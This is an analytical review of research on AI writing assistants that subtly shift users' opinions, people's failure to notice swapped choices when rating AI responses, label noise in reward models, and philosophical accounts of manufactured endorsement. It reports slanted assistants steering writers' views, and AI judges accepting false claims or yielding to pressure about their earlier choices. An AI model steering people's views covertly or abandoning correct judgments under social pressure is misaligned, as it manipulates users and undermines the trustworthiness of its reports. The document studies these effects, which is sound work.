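A second experiment, with 669 writers, tested whether people preferred the AI-assisted paragraph because they didn't know about these effects. Some writers saw a notice listing unwelcome effects, welcome ones or both, before they edited the paragraph and again before they chose. Writers who saw no notice preferred the AI-assisted paragraph in 57.8% of cases, and none of the notices reliably changed that rate.

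The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the notices described only what AI tends to do. A writer could believe the notice and still think the paragraph on the screen was an exception. A stronger test would show writers how readers had judged their own two paragraphs.

A shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) used a more specific disclosure. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar. The researchers then told them the study's real purpose and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. Among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points. Some may have liked the book regardless of why the chatbot had recommended it, so the small drop doesn't show that they approved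 of the influence.

### Making the AI distort less

Röttger and colleagues then tried to prevent the exaggeration in an experiment with 769 writers. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance made no reliable difference, so they used the readers' ratings to train two models. One predicted what stance readers would see in an AI-written paragraph. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict what stance readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. The AI drafted several versions, and the system picked the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's, with an extra penalty for exaggeration.

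This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers also preferred the AI-assisted paragraph less often (48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%), probably because the selected paragraphs had lost some of the qualities they wanted. The AI's advantages in clarity and apparent confidence each shrank by about 27%. Readers who find a paragraph clear and confident also tend to find it extreme, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others.

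### Liking the text and holding the view

People may pick the AI-assisted paragraph because it is well written or because it says what they think. In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI-assisted version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Those responses accounted for about a third of all choices in the main experiment. They are still ambiguous, because a paragraph can reflect an opinion better by stating the same opinion more clearly.

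Writers liked the AI's paragraphs less when an attempt to reduce exaggeration brought the stance closer to their own. This suggests that polish accounts for a good part of their approval, since writers who mainly wanted an accurate statement of their position should have liked those paragraphs more. But the paragraphs also became less clear, so the experiment can't fully separate the desire for polish from the desire for accuracy. Researchers could separate them by offering two equally clear paragraphs, one of them more extreme than the writer's own.

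Choosing the more forceful text can also be sensible. People sign petitions with stronger wording than they would use themselves because they want the petition to succeed. In later experiments by Röttger and colleagues, readers entrusted slightly more real money to AI-assisted writers and found their paragraphs somewhat more persuasive, mainly where the AI had changed readers' impressions most. A writer who wants to convince someone therefore has a reason to prefer the AI's version. An observer who treats that version as a measure of the writer's attitude will tend to overestimate how extreme the attitude is.

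The social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since the assistant shifted the opinions expressed in people's posts much more than those in their survey answers. Many writers evidently put more of the assistant's argument into their posts than they came to believe.

Writers who approve of the AI's prose can come to agree with its content. One person interviewed by Bhat's team said they had started to believe the suggestions because the text sounded like the work of someone who had researched the subject.

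### Remembering whose idea it was

Writers who know that a point came from the AI may have forgotten this a week later. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. For half of the problems, participants had to copy their ideas from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot half the time.

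About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. Few had expected a memory test. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and answered the same question about the wording.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
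|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92% | 92% | 85 |
| With AI | Own | 38% | 79% | 80 |
| Own | With AI | 64% | 80% | 80 |
| With AI | With AI | 79% | 89% | 79 |

When participants had written their own sentence about an idea from the chatbot, they correctly identified the source of the idea only 38% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They mostly said they had thought of it themselves. Their confidence in these answers was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

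Participants also made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with about a third of their own ideas when it had helped write the sentence. In a statement from the University of Bayreuth, Zindulka says that expecting students to report their AI use from memory is unrealistic, and recommends documenting the process from the start.

The test showed participants the sentences but not the original ideas. They may have recognised a sentence as their own and assumed that the idea was theirs too. But they can't have relied on this alone. If they had always assumed that an idea came from the same source as its sentence, they would have been wrong about roughly 80% of the ideas in both mixed cases. They were actually wrong about 62% and 36%, so they must have remembered something about where the ideas came from.

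Reactive writing tends to produce the combination that people remembered worst, an AI's idea in the person's own words. If people work out their attitudes partly from what they have written, forgetting that the AI contributed removes a reason to discount the text. This is speculative, since Zindulka and colleagues didn't measure attitudes and deliberately chose problems that weren't contentious. Their participants also used a separate chat window, and suggestions that appear inside the text may be even harder to tell apart from one's own words later.

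Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, found that 101 participants also had poor recall of whether an AI or a human had written text they had only read.

### What writers fail to notice

A writer may be unaware that the tool favours one side, that it has influenced them, or that their own view has changed. Researchers need to ask about each separately, because a writer can notice one and miss the others.

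Few participants in the social media experiment reported a slant, although some may have noticed more than they said, as people seem to do with swapped photographs. Writers who notice the slant can still be influenced by it. One person Bhat's team interviewed realised that the suggestions were all positive and resolved not to use them, but accepted a few to see how the tool worked and argued against others. The assistant therefore still shaped what the essay was about.

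People can also know that the assistant influenced them and still not suspect a slant. Another interviewee said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own and was glad of the help. In the social media experiment, participants reported influence more often when the assistant's suggestions supported their view. These participants had also accepted more suggestions, so their reports may have been accurate, but people may also find it easier to admit to influence they welcome.

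A change in their own views is probably the hardest for writers to notice, because they have to remember accurately what they thought before, and the 2023 participants' memories seem to have shifted along with their views. Some people do notice, such as an interviewee who said the suggestions had half convinced them that the harms of social media were greater and had led them to think less about the benefits. Researchers could estimate how common this is by recording people's opinions before they write and later asking them to recall those opinions.

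Writers who are warned that the AI is biased still have to work out whether the bias reached their own essay and whether it changed their minds, which may be one reason why warnings have failed. A record of which passages came from the AI would make some of the influence visible. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* describes a system that kept such a record, and its users felt more ownership of their text because it made them consider what the AI had contributed. But the record would miss ideas that writers took from suggestions and put in their own words, and it couldn't show whether writers had changed their minds. To see that, they would need a note of what they thought before they started.

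## Undetected swaps in the ratings used to train AI

The paid raters whose choices train reward models have less at stake than co-writers, because they compare replies to a stranger's question rather than approve sentences for their own essays. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choice, and separately measured how a reward model changes when some of its training choices are wrong. The two parts of the paper are less closely connected than Wu suggests.

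### The swapped response

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of short AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences that Anthropic collected. Participants read the conversation so far, saw the two responses side by side and selected the better one. On half of the trials, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. On four of those ten trials, the page showed the response they had rejected. It left out the other response and the labels A and B, so participants could discover the swap only by remembering what they had read.

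The 50 participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of them never objected. The share of swaps that passed without an objection, 91%, was about the same as in the original experiment with faces and considerably higher than in the moral survey.

One participant compared two answers to why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said Lucifer was itself a planet. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

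Wu had several language models sort the justifications by the response they seemed to describe, then checked the results by hand. Only 42 (21%) described the response on the page. Another 69 (34.5%) described the response the participant had really chosen, for example by praising details about Columbus that appeared only there. A further 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it".

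Only the 42 cases are clear examples of confabulation. Wu takes the 69 as a sign that people remembered their choice at some level without consciously noticing the swap, and calls this the first such evidence from text-based choice blindness. But McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) had already found something similar in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*. They had people in Ireland build pension portfolios, then showed them a version with one fund replaced. Among the explanations from people who didn't object, 62% still reflected the original preference and 20% implied that the preference had changed.

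Another possible explanation is that many of Wu's participants didn't read the new page properly. They had just read both responses and may have typed their reasons from memory. In the moral survey, the experimenter had people read the altered statement aloud, but nothing made these raters read the swapped text. If they didn't read it, their failure to notice the swap tells us little about how well they know their own preferences. The vague justifications fit this explanation too, since they would suit almost any response.

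Some raters noticed more than their justifications showed. Eleven objected at least once, and another nine never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. Together they make up 40% of the sample. Wu counted an objection only if the rater said outright that they had not selected this response. If a rater only complained that the response was poor, Wu counted the swap as missed.

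### From choices to rewards

To work out what wrong labels would do, it helps to know how a reward model learns from choices. The usual method relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward, which is just a number, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = reward of A − reward of B

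If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 80% if A's reward is higher by 1.39, and about 95% if A's reward is higher by 3. Conversely, if a share p of raters prefer A, the difference in rewards that best fits their choices is ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the log-odds. For 80% this is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so with enough labels the difference should settle near that value.

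Now suppose someone flips 20% of the labels at random. Of the 80% that favoured A, four-fifths still do, which is 64% of all labels. A fifth of the labels that favoured B now favour A, which adds 4%. A still wins with 68% of the labels, but the log-odds have fallen to ln(0.68 / 0.32), or 0.75, just over half of what they were.

| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A | Log-odds | Drop in accuracy of Wu's smaller model |
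|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Randomly flipping labels pulls A's share towards 50% but never makes B the winner, however many labels there are. A's lead disappears only when half of the labels are flipped, which makes the data equivalent to coin tosses.

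### Why accuracy barely moved

The last column of the table comes from the second part of the paper, in which Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 pairs from the same dataset after flipping some of the labels. Wu then measured their accuracy and reward margin on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model gives the higher reward to the response that people chose. The reward margin is how much higher that reward is on average.

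Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the margin depends on how much higher it scores. As expected from the worked example, the margin fell much more than accuracy did. It halved once 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy started at about two-thirds and fell by less than five points even with 30% of the labels flipped.

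The arithmetic explains the pattern better than it explains the exact figures. If a reward model reproduced its labels perfectly, the margin for a pair with 80% support would halve when 22% of the labels were flipped. More one-sided pairs would need fewer flips, and no pair would need more than 25%. The larger model's 33% is above that limit, so its rewards evidently don't match the proportions in the data exactly, which isn't very surprising after a single pass through the data.

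A model's rankings can also change while its accuracy barely does. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but on about 11% of test pairs it picked a different winner from the model trained on unflipped labels. Roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same clean labels would probably disagree on some pairs too, so the flipped labels may not have caused all of these changes.

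A developer who watched only accuracy probably wouldn't notice that a tenth of the labels were wrong. Wu shows that statistical tests can detect the errors, but the tests require several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, and developers usually have neither.

The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu finds this worrying because people are more likely to miss a swap when their preference is weak. But the test reversed every one of the closest pairs, whereas raters who can't decide between two responses would mislabel only about half of those pairs, which does less damage.

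### Choosing the best of several responses

Whether a smaller margin does harm depends on how developers use the rewards. Wu tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu used 200 prompts with 64 responses each and scored the winners with a reward model trained on unflipped labels. When the model used for selection was also trained on unflipped labels, selection improved the score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as more labels were flipped, and at 50% selection was effectively no better than picking a response at random.

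That last result was inevitable, since labels contain no information about what people prefer when half of them are flipped. Wu also points out that even this useless reward model gave its own picks higher scores as N grew, which looked like progress. Any scoring method would do the same, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32. Still, developers who judge a system by the scores they optimised it for could be misled in this way.

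Best-of-N selection depends only on the ranking. If flipping had just halved every difference in reward, the same response would have won each time. The losses at lower rates must therefore come from changes in the ranking, and the halved margin is a poor measure of the harm. Margins matter more in reinforcement learning, where developers usually penalise the language model for straying too far from its starting point. Halving all the rewards has the same effect there as doubling the penalty, so developers who knew about the halving could lower the penalty to compensate.

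### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, so Wu gave fifteen of them, all older than today's leading models, a similar test. Each judged 200 pairs, then received a calm follow-up message congratulating it on preferring the response it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Models could catch the error by checking their earlier reply, which was still in the conversation. When that reply gave a choice without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models gave way far more often to open pressure, with the median model doing so 91% of the time when the follow-up message named its choice correctly but urged it to reconsider.

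### A missed swap and a wrong label

Wu connects the two parts of the paper by arguing that raters construct their preferences on the spot, that their labels are therefore unstable, and that reward models absorb the instability without anyone noticing. The experiments don't establish that the labels are unstable.

In the human experiment, the software recorded each participant's choice before swapping the response. An AI company collecting ratings this way would have received the original choice, whatever the participant wrote on the next page. Wu argues that the wrong label enters the data whether raters miss a swap or notice it and keep quiet. This would be true if something had switched the label, but nobody switches it in ordinary rating work.

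In the second part, Wu chose how many labels to flip and flipped them with a computer, so those flips didn't come from choice blindness either. The 91% and the 16% measure different things, and we can't infer from the 91% that real datasets are anywhere near the 16%.

People can miss most swaps and still choose consistently. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between pairs of faces, swapped some of their choices, and later asked them to choose again from the same pairs. Participants noticed only a third of the swaps, even counting those they reported at the end. When their choice hadn't been swapped, they picked the same face again 93% of the time. They had recently explained and rated those choices, which may have helped them remember. In a second experiment without the ratings, participants missed three-quarters of the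 swaps but still repeated 83% of their unswapped choices.

The swaps affected later choices. In the first experiment, participants chose their original face again in only 57% of swapped pairs, and in 44% of those where they hadn't noticed the swap. Longer exposure to the rejected face doesn't seem to explain this fully. When Johansson and colleagues had other participants look at the rejected face for ten seconds without pretending it was their choice, participants repeated 78% of their original choices, compared with 62% after a swap. So a false record can change what people prefer next time, but only if they are shown it.

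Such swaps could happen by accident. Wu mentions a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that lasted for months until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. A company might try to catch such errors by showing raters their recorded choices and asking for reasons, but Wu's experiment suggests that many raters would give reasons for the wrong response.

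The study has other limits as evidence about professional raters. It had only fifty participants, who had no personal connection to the texts and would have forgotten most of them within minutes. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They may have been careless, or the pairs may have been very close. Silent detection also seems to vary with the material. In the second experiment in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which used faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, compared with 83% for colour photographs. Nobody has run a recognition test with AI responses.

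### How consistently raters repeat themselves

Asking people to judge the same responses twice is a more direct way to test whether their choices are stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this on a small scale while studying whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them. Participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time: 74% when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

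The earlier arithmetic gives 68% agreement if a rater leans towards one reply in each pair and each choice has a 20% chance of going against that leaning. Two choices will then both follow it 64% of the time and both go against it 4% of the time. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore make about a fifth of all labels go against the rater's own leaning. But the 68% comes from only 75 comparisons, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 31%. Some of the apparent reversals may also have been milder, because raters could answer that the two replies were about the same.

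If the share is near a fifth, it is higher than the flip rate at which Wu's smaller model lost half its margin. But comparing the two would count the same noise twice, because the labels Wu treated as clean before flipping some of them came from people who were presumably inconsistent too.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated judgments in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses out of 100, there were 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.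 One rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Not every such difference is a mistake. Someone scoring a greeting may be comparing it with other responses, and a change in wording can make a dangerous request look more innocent. Raters also seem more consistent when they only have to describe what they see. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were. When they judged some pairs again in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point on a five-point scale, though a one-point change is enough to turn a slight preference into a tie.

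The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require raters to be consistent. It treats four raters out of five picking A the same as one rater picking A four times out of five. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it can be reasonable to treat such variation as a weak preference, but they object that the formula can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses.

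Rating errors may also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Severe raters may score as more consistent because anyone who gives nearly everything 100 will look very consistent, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that inconsistency makes people lenient.

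The direction of errors can matter more than their number, because errors that all lean one way don't cancel out. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions might push many raters the same way, but they don't yet have data to show it. In the earlier example, suppose an influence persuades 40% of A's supporters to choose B and none of B's supporters to choose A. This changes 32% of the labels and lowers A's share from 80% to 48%, so B wins. If the same number of labels had changed at random, A would still have won with 61%.

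### Asking raters to choose again

Wu lists repeat testing among the next steps for research. A useful version would have professional raters judge a set of pairs, show them the response they rejected as if they had chosen it in some cases, and ask them to choose again a few days later with the responses in the opposite order. The repeat choices on unswapped pairs would show how reliable the original labels were. Researchers could then check whether the raters who missed the most swaps also changed their minds most often about the unswapped pairs, as Wu's argument requires.

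The swapped pairs couldn't settle that question, because the swap may have changed what the rater preferred. Researchers could use them to measure how long such a change lasts when people choose between two texts. They could also train one reward model on the first round of choices and another on the second, then compare the responses the two models select. The labels would differ because raters had changed their minds, so researchers wouldn't have to decide how many labels to flip.

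## What makes an endorsement manufactured

An endorsement needs more than a cause to count as manufactured. Suppose a rater is shown the response she rejected as if she had chosen it, and days later she really does prefer it. The swap caused her new preference, but something caused her old one too. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the observation that nobody is self-made and that all sorts of influences explain people's values. If having a cause were enough, every endorsement would be manufactured, and the term wouldn't help us tell good evidence from bad.

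Some philosophers come close to accepting this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes an incompatibilist view, on which people fail to govern themselves whenever events outside their control determine their motives. On this view, brainwashing is an especially vivid case of a general problem. Most writers on autonomy, or self-government, look for a narrower answer. They agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy but disagree about why.

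### Standing behind a view now

On structural accounts, a desire is a person's own if they identify with it now, regardless of how they came to have it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave one such account in a 1971 paper, which distinguished desires for things, such as a drug, from second-order desires about which of those desires should move one to act. An addict may want the drug but also want not to act on that craving. Frankfurt described what moves such an addict as "a force other than his own", as quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College. He was writing about desires and actions, but the idea extends easily to opinions, which would be a person's own if they endorse them on reflection.

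Frankfurt claimed that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then as far as responsibility goes "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). He added only that the person's attitudes must fit together reasonably well. An advantage of this view is that nobody has to investigate a person's upbringing before taking their word.

Mele's main counterexample is a woman who has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer. In the morning she acts on her new values without reservation, so by Frankfurt's standard she is fully responsible. Mele thinks it is easy to feel that she isn't.

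The people who defended the wrong answer about e-mail surveillance are a much milder version of this case. A structural theorist could say that an altered answer often fits badly with a person's other attitudes, as with the man who found it strange to oppose illegal downloading when he did it himself. But the woman who argued against a tax on the rich showed no sign of strain. A good fit also proves little, because, as Christman points out, thorough conditioning could leave someone with a perfectly coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life, that somebody else had designed.

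The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) raises a related problem. If someone has manipulated a person, her judgments about her own desires may be as tainted as the desires themselves. Checking those judgments requires further judgments, which may be tainted too, and so on without end.

### How the view arose

Historical accounts look at how a person came to have a desire or value. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed. In simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

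1. they didn't resist its development when they attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended;
2. their lack of resistance wasn't due to something that inhibits self-reflection;
3. their reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman was mainly concerned with preferences and left open whether his account also covers beliefs. The account gives a plausible result for the Swedish survey, since a participant who had watched the slip of paper peel off the page would surely have objected. The co-writing experiment is harder to judge. Writers who were told about the assistant's slant presumably attended to it somewhat, but their views still shifted as much as everyone else's. If they saw no reason to resist, they may meet the first condition. If they tried to resist and failed, they don't meet it, and we can't tell from the experiment which happened.

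Imaginary people with no past are the hardest cases for historical accounts. Mele's Athena magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. If self-government requires the right kind of past, nothing Athena does in her first moment can be her own, although she has more control over her values than most of us. Mele isn't sure she is possible, but he avoids the problem by requiring only the absence of a certain kind of past. Roughly, people aren't responsible for an action if manipulators suddenly replaced their long-standing values without their consent, and their old values would have ruled the action out. Athena meets this requirement because she had no earlier values to replace, but the kind woman doesn't.

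This version is too narrow to settle the survey cases, because altering someone's answer about surveillance doesn't replace their system of values. It is also about praise and blame, which can be a separate question from whether an answer is good evidence of what someone thinks. Another of Mele's characters, Phil, believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves credit or blame. Surgeons secretly give him the opposite belief overnight, and the next day he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele doubts that most readers would deny Phil credit for helping. But anyone who asked Phil whether people deserve credit would get an answer that the surgeons had chosen. Someone who wants to learn what Phil thinks, and why, therefore has good reason to care about the operation, even if it makes no difference to whether he deserves credit.

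### Whether it could have gone the other way

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) offers a way to separate the influences that matter from the other causes of a choice. He imagines a man who keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon. A cafeteria owner puts the bacon below eye level, and the man doesn't take any. He was free to take it, and his choice agrees with his deepest commitments. But according to Enoch, something is missing, because the man didn't stay loyal to his commitments through his own control of the situation. An explanation of why he left the bacon is inadequate if it doesn't mention the owner. A friendly word that morning or the temperature of the room may also have helped, but the explanation wouldn't normally need to include them.

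We can ask the same kind of question about an endorsement. To explain why someone favours surveillance, we would usually mention terrorism, or perhaps a low regard for privacy, but to explain why the participant in the park favours it, we have to mention the slip of paper.

A more definite test is whether the same influence would have produced the opposite endorsement. Both kinds of experiment worked in both directions. The Swedish forms led people on either side of an issue to defend the other side. In the 2023 social media experiment, the favourable and critical assistants moved survey answers by similar amounts in opposite directions. The 2026 co-writing experiments provide less evidence of reversibility because the assistant took only one side of each topic.

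A manufactured endorsement, though, is one that could have gone the other way just as easily, which is harder to show. On the Argentine website, people kept far fewer altered answers than unaltered ones, which suggests that many people's existing views partly protected them. But those who accepted a false answer would very probably have accepted the true one as well, so their recorded answer could have gone either way.

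One objection is that opinions formed by good arguments are reversible too. A strong essay in favour of the death penalty will persuade some readers, and a strong essay against it might have persuaded the same people. If reversibility is enough to make an opinion manufactured, then anyone who changes their mind after reading an essay has a manufactured opinion.

The criterion must therefore also require that the reasons for and against stay the same. The researchers reversed the survey just by gluing a slip of paper to a page, without any change in the facts about terrorism or privacy. But an honest author needs equally good evidence to write an equally convincing essay for the other side, and that evidence may not exist.

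Some arguments are still suspect, however. On many disputed issues, an advocate can make a persuasive case for either side by leaving out half of the material. Each argument may be sound even though the advocate didn't choose it by weighing the reasons on both sides. The slanted writing assistants worked this way, because a hidden instruction fixed their side in advance. This selection matters less when people also hear the other side, as jurors do in a trial.

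### Whether it survives disclosure

A second criterion is whether the person would keep the view after learning how it arose. Christman discusses Robert Young's 1980 version, in which a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning what process produced it. Christman objects that severe enough conditioning could make people identify with the desire even then.

Manufacturing an endorsement may not take intense conditioning. Co-writers who learned of the assistant's slant immediately after writing still gave shifted answers. Nobody knows whether the effect of altered survey answers also persists after disclosure, because the Lund researchers collected their final ratings before telling participants about the alterations.

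People can keep a view after learning how they came to hold it because they haven't had time to reconsider it, or because they have reconsidered it and think it is right. Only the second reason counts much in the view's favour, so a fair test would give people time and the other side's arguments. Giving up the view is ambiguous too. Someone who learns that she became a vegetarian under pressure from a former boyfriend may start eating meat out of resentment, even if her concern for animals was sensible.

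Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude contains a disclosure condition, which Askell and colleagues call a heuristic. They consider it "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude is trying to influence someone in ways it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing" or "expects the person to be upset about if they learned about it".

The second half of the heuristic concerns whether the person would be upset, not whether they would keep the view. The researchers reported that the Swedish participants who had defended a reversed opinion were surprised and curious when they found out. An influence can therefore reverse what people say without upsetting them much. The first half would flag the trick more easily, since the experimenters could hardly have disclosed it while carrying it out.

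The heuristic also applies only when Claude is trying to influence someone, and a writing assistant can lean to one side without trying to influence anyone. Other passages partly cover this case. Askell and colleagues want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people that even small nudges could have a large effect on society.

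They also state a broader condition, that AI should help people "reflect in ways they would endorse". This is a reasonable aim, but it faces the same regress as structural accounts, because an influence that changed how people reflect might also change which ways of reflecting they endorse.

### Whether it depends on reasons

The constitution defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Legitimate means include evidence, demonstrations, well-reasoned arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. This distinction is close to a third criterion, responsiveness to reasons, which a view meets if it would change when the reasons for it failed.

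The woman who argued against taxing the rich said that high earners had often studied hard and invested a lot. Suppose she then learned that most of them had inherited their money. If she wavered, her view would depend at least partly on the reason she gave. If she immediately found another argument for the same conclusion, her view would seem to depend on something else, perhaps on having seen her mark at 15%.

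None of the experiments tried this. The closest evidence is that people who only read the altered answer aloud, without giving reasons, also moved towards it. This suggests that arguments aren't the whole cause of the change, although these people may have thought of reasons silently without being asked to.

Taken alone, the criterion would classify too many ordinary opinions as manufactured. Many people keep an opinion after losing an argument about it, and most of them haven't been manipulated. The criterion can also miss opinions that were manufactured. A co-writer who turned against social media because of a claim about harassment might drop the view as soon as she learned the claim was false. She is responding properly to the reasons she has, but the assistant strongly influenced which reasons those were.

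Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts on which people govern themselves if they can revise their motives in light of their own beliefs. On more demanding accounts, they must respond to a sufficiently wide range of the reasons that actually exist. The co-writer meets the first standard, but whether she meets the second depends on how she would respond to the arguments the assistant left out.

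Reversibility, with the reasons held constant, is the best test of whether an endorsement was manufactured. The other two criteria are better tests of whether the person has since made it their own. Someone might learn where a view came from, look properly at both sides, and keep the view for reasons she would be willing to give up. The original influence would then no longer explain well why she holds it.

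### Four cases

| Case | Reversible with the same reasons? | Would it survive disclosure? | Does it respond to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answer, accepted and defended | Yes, very probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Co-written opinion, kept afterwards | Yes, if either assistant would have moved the writer | Often, in the short term | Perhaps only to the reasons the writer saw |
| Debater persuaded by her assigned side | Only if either side would have persuaded her | Yes, she knew all along | Probably |
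| Student convinced by a teacher | Not if the evidence decides what the teacher says | Usually | Yes, if the student can question it |

An altered answer is the clearest case of manufactured endorsement, at least in the first few minutes. It is less clear after a week, because participants who still held the new view may have talked about it with friends and found better grounds for it, or may only have remembered roughly where their mark was.

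Whether a co-written opinion is manufactured depends largely on whether the assistant affected it. Most of the people who wrote with the favourable assistant in 2023 and then called social media good for society would probably have said so anyway. Using a slanted tool doesn't by itself make their endorsement manufactured.

The debater is harder to classify. A coin toss gives her one side of a motion, she prepares the arguments for it, and by the end of the evening she believes it. Nobody has deceived her, and she has probably studied the other side in order to answer it. If she comes away convinced of whichever side she draws, her endorsement is manufactured, and someone who hears it learns mostly how the coin landed. But if she has argued forty motions and this is the first to convince her, the coin toss explains only why she studied the arguments. Something about them presumably explains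 why she believed these and not the others.

The term "manufactured" describes where an endorsement came from and how much an observer can learn from it. It doesn't imply that anyone is to blame, so it can apply to the first debater's opinion even though she has done nothing foolish and nobody has wronged her.

Students accept a great deal because a teacher says it, much as the survey participants accepted an answer because it was on their form, and many students would have believed a teacher who said the opposite. The difference between the two cases must lie in what determines the teacher's message. If the teacher would say something else when the evidence changed, the student's trust connects her view to the evidence even if she can't assess it herself. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that people can reasonably rely on encyclopedias and doctors as long as their trust is sensitive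 to how reliable the source is. This test works better for chemistry than for the death penalty, where it is much less clear what evidence would show that the teacher was wrong.

Some teaching still fails. *Personal Autonomy* gives the example of an education that leaves people unable to question their own attitudes. *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019) discusses a subtler kind. It argues that none of the main accounts of autonomy can explain why certain indoctrinated people lack it even though they endorse their views on reflection, and it proposes a further condition on people's emotional state and emotional dependence on others. A student who can't bear to disappoint her teacher might consider every objection and still be unable to take any of them seriously.

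### The argument step by step

With these distinctions, the argument from the experiments can be stated more exactly:

1. Some participants sincerely endorsed a view opposed to the one they had held or would otherwise have given.
2. The altered record or the slanted assistant produced that endorsement.
3. The same influence could have produced the opposite endorsement just as easily, with the reasons unchanged.
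4. An endorsement that arose in this way is manufactured, even if the person can now give reasons for it.
5. So endorsement can be manufactured.

One objection to the first premise is that participants were playing along. Hall and colleagues tested whether people would "endorse and argue for the opposite view", and someone can argue for a view on request without endorsing it. The results from Tübingen make this a serious worry. But the premise requires only that some participants were sincere, and playing along is a poor explanation for the answers people kept on the Argentine website or for the shifts that lasted a week in Lund.

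Many participants were probably already torn, which may explain why the swap worked on them. A critic could therefore dispute the second by saying that the swap merely exposed the other side of their opinion. But the Lund comparison of altered and unaltered answers shows that the swap still influenced which side people took.

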